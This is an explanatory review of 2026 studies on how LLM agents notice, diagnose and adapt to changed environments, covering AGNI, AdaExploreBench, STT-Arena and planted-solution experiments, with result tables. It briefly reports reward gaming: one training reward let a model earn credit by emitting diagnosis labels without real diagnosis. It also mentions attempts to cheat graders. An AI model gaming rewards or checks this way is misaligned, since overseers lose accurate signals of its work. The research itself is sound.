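An error message is hard to miss, but it appears only if the change blocks an action. An agent can tell from a falling reward that something is wrong, but not what. Repeating a test proves less in a noisier environment. One missing packet of spaghetti proves little, because a few items were always missing. In software, the same command on the same input usually gives the same result, so a single different result can be enough to show that something has changed.

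### Breaking one assumption on purpose

Testing agents on this requires changes that disrupt what they normally do but leave the task solvable. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a pipeline called AGNI that makes such changes automatically. It is for agents that work in a Linux terminal, where they type commands and read the output. Each task has an instruction, an environment and a grader, which is a program that checks the result. AGNI changes only the environment:

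1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts and lists the unstated assumptions behind them. They concern what the agent will see, which tools it has, what it may do and how the system will respond.
3. GPT-5.5 designs changes that each break one assumption. For each change, it also writes a solution that works in the new environment.
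4. AGNI runs both solutions. The original one must fail, and the new one must satisfy the same grader. GPT-5.5 must also succeed in at least one of eight fresh attempts, with no hint about the change.
5. GPT-5.5 reads the fresh attempts step by step. AGNI rejects the change if any attempt succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI changed the logs' text encoding to one that puts a zero byte between the letters, so the usual search command reports zero matches without an error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent.

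The agents in this test start in the changed environment and never see the original, so the change is only relative to what the model learned to expect in training.

### Success before and after the change

Singh and colleagues tested seven models, giving each five attempts at both versions of every task. On the largest set, with 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On two other sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The table gives percentages for the largest set, and its last column is the share of runs in the changed environment in which the agent repeated a failed approach at least once, either exactly or with a superficial variation.

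| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Loss in points | Runs with a repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 15.2 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 27.8 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 40.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 28.1 |

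Success on the original tasks only roughly predicts which agent will perform best after the environment changes. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points lower than both on the changed ones.

The comparison may favour GPT-5.5, because AGNI kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve. It could also work against GPT-5.5, because the changes target its habits. But the other models shared most of those habits. Across all models and task sets, between 91% and 99% of runs used the part of the environment that AGNI had changed.

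An agent may score lower on a changed task because the task is harder, even if it noticed the change. Singh and colleagues therefore ran the changed tasks again with an instruction that stated the change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Agents given the instruction didn't have to notice or diagnose the change, so the comparison cannot show which of the two is harder.

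### Noticing without repairing

To separate the two, GPT-5.5 labelled each step of the runs in the changed environments. An agent *recognized* a change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, and *diagnosed* it if it identified the changed condition well enough to guide a response. It *revised* its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. The table compares two of the models.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
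|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 80.6% of runs | 80.0% of runs |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change equally often, but Grok-4.20's rate fell by 25 points between recognition and diagnosis and by another 8 between diagnosis and revision. After repeating a method that had failed, Grok-4.20 did so again on its next step 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

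In two runs, GPT-5.4-mini had to start a server in the background, but AGNI had blocked `nohup`, the command that agents normally used for this. The agent got the message "Operation not permitted" in both runs. In one, it read the server's log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server without it. In the other, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got the server to work.

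The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 is not quite fair. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort, which lets a model write out more of its thinking before it acts, while Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning switched off. Raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, although Kimi-2.6 did slightly better at medium effort than at high. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs, and its labels rely partly on what an agent writes about its reasoning, so an agent that writes less may get less credit for a diagnosis. The results still show that two agents can notice a change equally often but differ greatly in what they do next.

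An engineer can retrain the grocery model without knowing why it broke, but an agent that changes its commands without diagnosing the problem is mostly guessing. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, and 20% of the time when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, because changes that are hard to diagnose may also leave more work to do afterwards.

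### Rules that change partway through

AGNI's agents have to question what they learned in training. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an agent learn a rule through its own experiments, then changes the rule without telling the agent.

Each of the 256 episodes gives the agent a job, such as scheduling factory orders. It receives cases with eight numerical inputs and chooses one of four actions, from leaving things alone to the strongest intervention. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and only three of the inputs matter. In the simplest family of rules, the need for intervention is a weighted sum:

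e = b + Σ w_j x_j

Here x_j is input j, rescaled to the range −1 to 1, w_j is its weight and b is a constant. The other three families depend on the weakest condition, the strongest condition or a fixed order of priority. The agent knows the four families but not which one applies.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may probe the rule with up to 16 cases it invents, and it sees what all four actions would have earned on each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, a new input replaces one of the three inputs that matter, and another of the three starts to have the opposite effect. The agent still sees what its choices earn, but the cases and choices disappear from its record. Falling rewards can therefore alert it to a change, but it needs new probes to work out what changed.

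Wang and colleagues score the choices with a calibrated accuracy, which is 0% for random choices and 100% for perfect ones, with partial credit for good second choices. They also ask the agent to describe the rule before the change and at the end, and compare the difference between its two answers with the three true changes (one input removed, one added, one reversed). The score for change recognition is

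2 × right / (2 × right + wrong + missed)

An agent that gets the replacement right but misses the reversal scores 4/5, or 80%. Despite its name, this score measures diagnosis, because an agent that notices a change but can't say what it was gets no credit.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7% |
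| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 6.3% |

Six of the models had learned something useful before the change. Their calibrated accuracy dropped by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change, and all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

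Wang and colleagues also ran seven of the models, all except Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a rule that never changed. Calibrated accuracy was on average 5.3 points higher than when the rule changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while the two weakest models gained less than one point because they had hardly learned the first rule either. GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points, but it may have made up for the change with extra probing, since it made 99 probes per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't.

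### Testing old answers again

Repeating an old probe is an especially direct test in this benchmark because chance plays no part in the results, so a different result means the rule has changed. The same result is weaker evidence that the rule hasn't changed, because some changes don't affect every probe. When an input reverses its effect and its weight keeps the same size, the weighted sum changes by 2w_j x_j. This change is zero if the input was in the middle of its range in the old probe, where x_j is zero. To detect the reversal, the agent has to repeat a probe in which that input was high or low.

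A given model tended to recognize changes better in episodes where it repeated more probes. But the models that repeated the most probes did not necessarily get the best results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 old probes per episode and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 10, yet Gemini was better at identifying the changes and choosing actions.

In one episode, GPT-6 Sol collected evidence that a rule had changed but didn't use it. It was scheduling factory orders, partly based on the trend in a production line's output, measured from −16 to 16. At first, a rising trend called for weaker intervention, but after the change it called for stronger intervention. GPT-6 Sol then probed two cases that differed only in this trend, at −1 and +1. The payoff for the second-strongest action rose from −0.08 to 0.12, consistent with the new rule. But for a later order with a steeply falling trend, GPT-6 Sol chose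 the strongest action when the second-weakest was best. At the end of the episode, it still reported that a rising trend called for weaker intervention.

All eight models found reversals harder to identify than replacements. Together they identified 33.5% of the inputs that had been added or removed, but only 10.8% of the reversals. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash identified only 27.7% of the reversals, compared with 73.6% for replacements. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it reports the input's direction correctly both before and after the change, while an added or removed input requires only one correct direction. But in 36% of episodes, agents did not update at all, and their description of the rule at the end was identical to the one before the change.

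When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of probes before every batch, the average across seven models rose from 43 to 63 probes per episode, but calibrated accuracy did not improve. GPT-6 Sol's fell by 7.9 points. In another version, they kept completed cases in the agents' record, and calibrated accuracy rose by an average of 10.3 points. Qwen3.8-27B, however, almost stopped repeating old probes and did 3.9 points worse, perhaps because it relied on cases from before the change. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can learn from good evidence but often choose uninformative probes. This is plausible, but they did not measure the quality of the probes directly.

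Agents also have to weigh checking against the resources it uses, and some do nearly all their checking at the start. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had five models play a grid game in which they had to find keys and reach a door. An agent could use energy to look further or reveal hidden squares. The stronger models did this mostly in their first few steps and then almost stopped, although the environment changed every 25 steps.

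The agents may be behaving like the learner that stops checking after early successes, but there are other possible explanations. An agent has the most to discover at the start of a game, and many successful games were short. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many ended before the first shift. The game's log could also show that a shift had happened, which makes this a weak test of whether agents notice shifts themselves.

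### Unexpected help and outdated plans

Agents can also overlook information that would make their task easier. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution in each task's environment, usually as a file called `solution.sh`. They counted how often an agent's commands revealed the solution and how often the agent then opened, ran or requested it.

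| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs in which the solution came into view | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal work | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks in apps | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. In AppWorld, a command returned the complete solution to the task, as documented in its help page. This page appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, and the model used the command in 0.5% of runs.

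An agent might have a good reason to leave such a file alone, because copying a ready-made answer can count as cheating. To test this, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after the solution appeared. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. The agents typically didn't mention the solution in their reasoning. When the researchers put the solution in the user's request instead, the agents used it and completed many more tasks.

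Adding a file-editing tool to a plain command line improved results on software repairs but made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a dedicated editor start editing without first exploring their environment. More reasoning effort made agents more likely to use the solution on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs at low effort and 37% at high effort.

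These results seem to conflict with AGNI, where GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of runs. The results probably differ because AGNI's changes interfere with the agent's plan, while an agent can ignore a helpful file and carry on. Real-world changes can be of either kind. If the supplier added a second file with the new delivery times and left the old one in place, the grocery agent could keep reading the old file without getting an error.

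*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which their plans become outdated partway through. For example, prices change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight, so it has to compare them again. In some of the 227 tasks, the change makes success impossible, and the agent has to tell the user. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. Four models also tried versions without the changes, and all four did better on those.

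When Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, they found three recurring faults:

- Some agents kept acting on an outdated state, for example by retrying a route after it had closed.
- Others saw that something was wrong but misread the cause. One treated a legal restriction as a technical fault.
- Others made a repair and didn't verify it. One moved resources to where they were needed but never checked that they covered the full demand.

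Hui and colleagues illustrate these faults with examples, so their analysis doesn't show how common each is. Some of AGNI's figures are relevant to the last fault. Depending on the model, between 11% and 31% of runs in the changed environments ended immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

### What each study measures

The studies differ in which part of the problem they measure: noticing a change, diagnosing it or revising the strategy.

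| Study | What the agent faces | Noticing | Diagnosing | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A broken assumption from the start | Yes, by a model's labels | Yes, by a model's labels | Yes, by labels and task success |
| Wang and colleagues | A hidden rule that changes partway | Only indirectly | Yes, by the reported changes | Yes, by later accuracy |
| Hui and colleagues | A plan that becomes outdated | Examples only | Examples only | Yes, by task success |
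| Engländer and colleagues | Unexpected help, with no change | Partly, by use of the help | No | No |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Repeated shifts in a game | No | No | Only indirectly, by games won |

All of these studies found agents that did not act on useful evidence they had or could have obtained. The studies by Singh, Wang and Hui and their colleagues suggest that diagnosis is often an obstacle. AGNI and STT-Arena also found that models can rank differently in a changed environment than in a stable one.

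The percentages are less general than this pattern. Researchers designed the changes, often with a model's help, and most tasks contain only one change or one planned set of changes. AGNI's agents had at most 32 turns per task, so its results may not apply to agents that work for days. Most of the models tested are also no longer the newest. The most recent, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, still had trouble with diagnosis in AdaExploreBench.

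### Training agents on changed environments

Ordinary training does little to make agents more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt each task many times and reinforces the successful attempts. They compared training sets of 8,000 tasks each. One set contained only ordinary tasks, while in the others AGNI had changed the environments of half the tasks. The test tasks were new to the model.

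| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Changed as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half changed, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half changed, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Same tasks, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary training improved both scores but left their ratio the same. Training on changed environments more than doubled success on the changed tasks, with little or no loss on the original ones. In the last row, the model also had to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Labelling may help because it makes the model consider whether it needs a diagnosis before it tries another fix.

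Rewarding these steps directly worked less well. One reward gave the model credit for trying new fixes after a failure if it had first labelled an action as diagnosing or revising. The model then used one of these labels soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and its success on the changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The reward depended on the labels and commands, so the model could earn it without a correct diagnosis.

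AGNI changed both the training tasks and the test tasks, so the model may have learned to expect the kinds of change that AGNI makes. On tasks from another benchmark, also changed by AGNI, the success rate was only 5.0% after training on changed tasks, compared with 2.7% after ordinary training.

Editing the training examples can also help. Hui and colleagues had a language model edit successful runs so that the agent diagnosed the cause of a change, refreshed its view of the environment and verified the result. A four-billion-parameter model completed 10.6% of the STT-Arena tasks before training, 23.1% after training on the unedited runs and 25.1% after training on the edited ones. Efficiency improved more noticeably, with the average number of tool calls falling from 32.7 to 15.3.

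Engländer and colleagues had less success. They trained agents on runs that began with curious exploration, runs in which files disappeared and came back, and runs in which the agent had to recover from misleading steps. None of these made agents more likely to use the solutions they found. The researchers suspect that the usual training examples are part of the cause, because the environment in those examples never contradicts the expert's plan, so a model learns to look only for the information it expects.
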